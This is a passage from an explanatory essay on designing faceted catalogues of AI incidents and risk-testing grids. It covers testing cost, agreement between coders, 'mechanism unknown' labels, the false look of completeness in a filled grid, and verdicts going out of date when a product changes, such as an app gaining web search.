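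All three tests check for a known mechanism in a new setting. The grid has no row for a mechanism that nobody has described, so it can reveal one only by accident, when a test fails in an unexpected way. Facets make these failures easier to notice, because the developer can label every unexplained one "mechanism unknown", list them all across shops, hospitals and publishers, and look for a pattern that no single customer could see.

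### The cost of a larger grid

Nine cells are manageable, but real catalogues have longer lists. Crossing the 25 uses in Annex III with the Code's 37 sources and five types of risk gives:

25 × 37 × 5 = 4,625 cells

An editor has to define only 25 + 37 + 5 = 67 labels, so the catalogue is easy to store. Most of the work is in testing the combinations. Testers can reduce it by leaving out the types of risk, because one test can check for several kinds of harm. That leaves 25 × 37 = 925 combinations of use and source, which would still take one person almost four years at a day each. AI agents could run many of these tests much faster, but people would still have to decide which combinations make sense and what would count as a failure in each. A developer with limited time should probably start with combinations of a known mechanism and a use in which mistakes are hard to reverse.

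More labels also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of three facets, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. Coders disagree in single-index catalogues too, and it does more harm there because an entry may end up where half its readers will never look. With facets, coders can disagree about the mechanism and still file the incident correctly under medicine.

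Most of the disagreement will be about mechanisms, because they are the hardest facet to observe. Requiring a mechanism label encourages guessing, and guesses look like findings once they are in a database. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details to CVE records, avoids this with a label for cases with too little information to identify the weakness. An AI catalogue needs a similar label, and its editors should expect to use it often.

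A full grid can also mislead people more than a short list. Students and mechanics who studied an incomplete diagram of car trouble underestimated what was missing, and a grid with 925 completed cells looks far more complete than that diagram did. But somebody chose the labels that define those cells. Before September 2022, a developer could have completed a grid like this without a row for prompt injection, and no blank cell would have shown that it was missing.

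Completed cells also go out of date. If the publisher lets its story app search the web, outside text will reach the model and the "impossible" in the top row will be wrong. The developer may never hear about the change, so the developer should record the condition along with the verdict, as the table does with "no outside text reaches the model". The publisher can then see that the cell needs to be reassessed because of the new feature.
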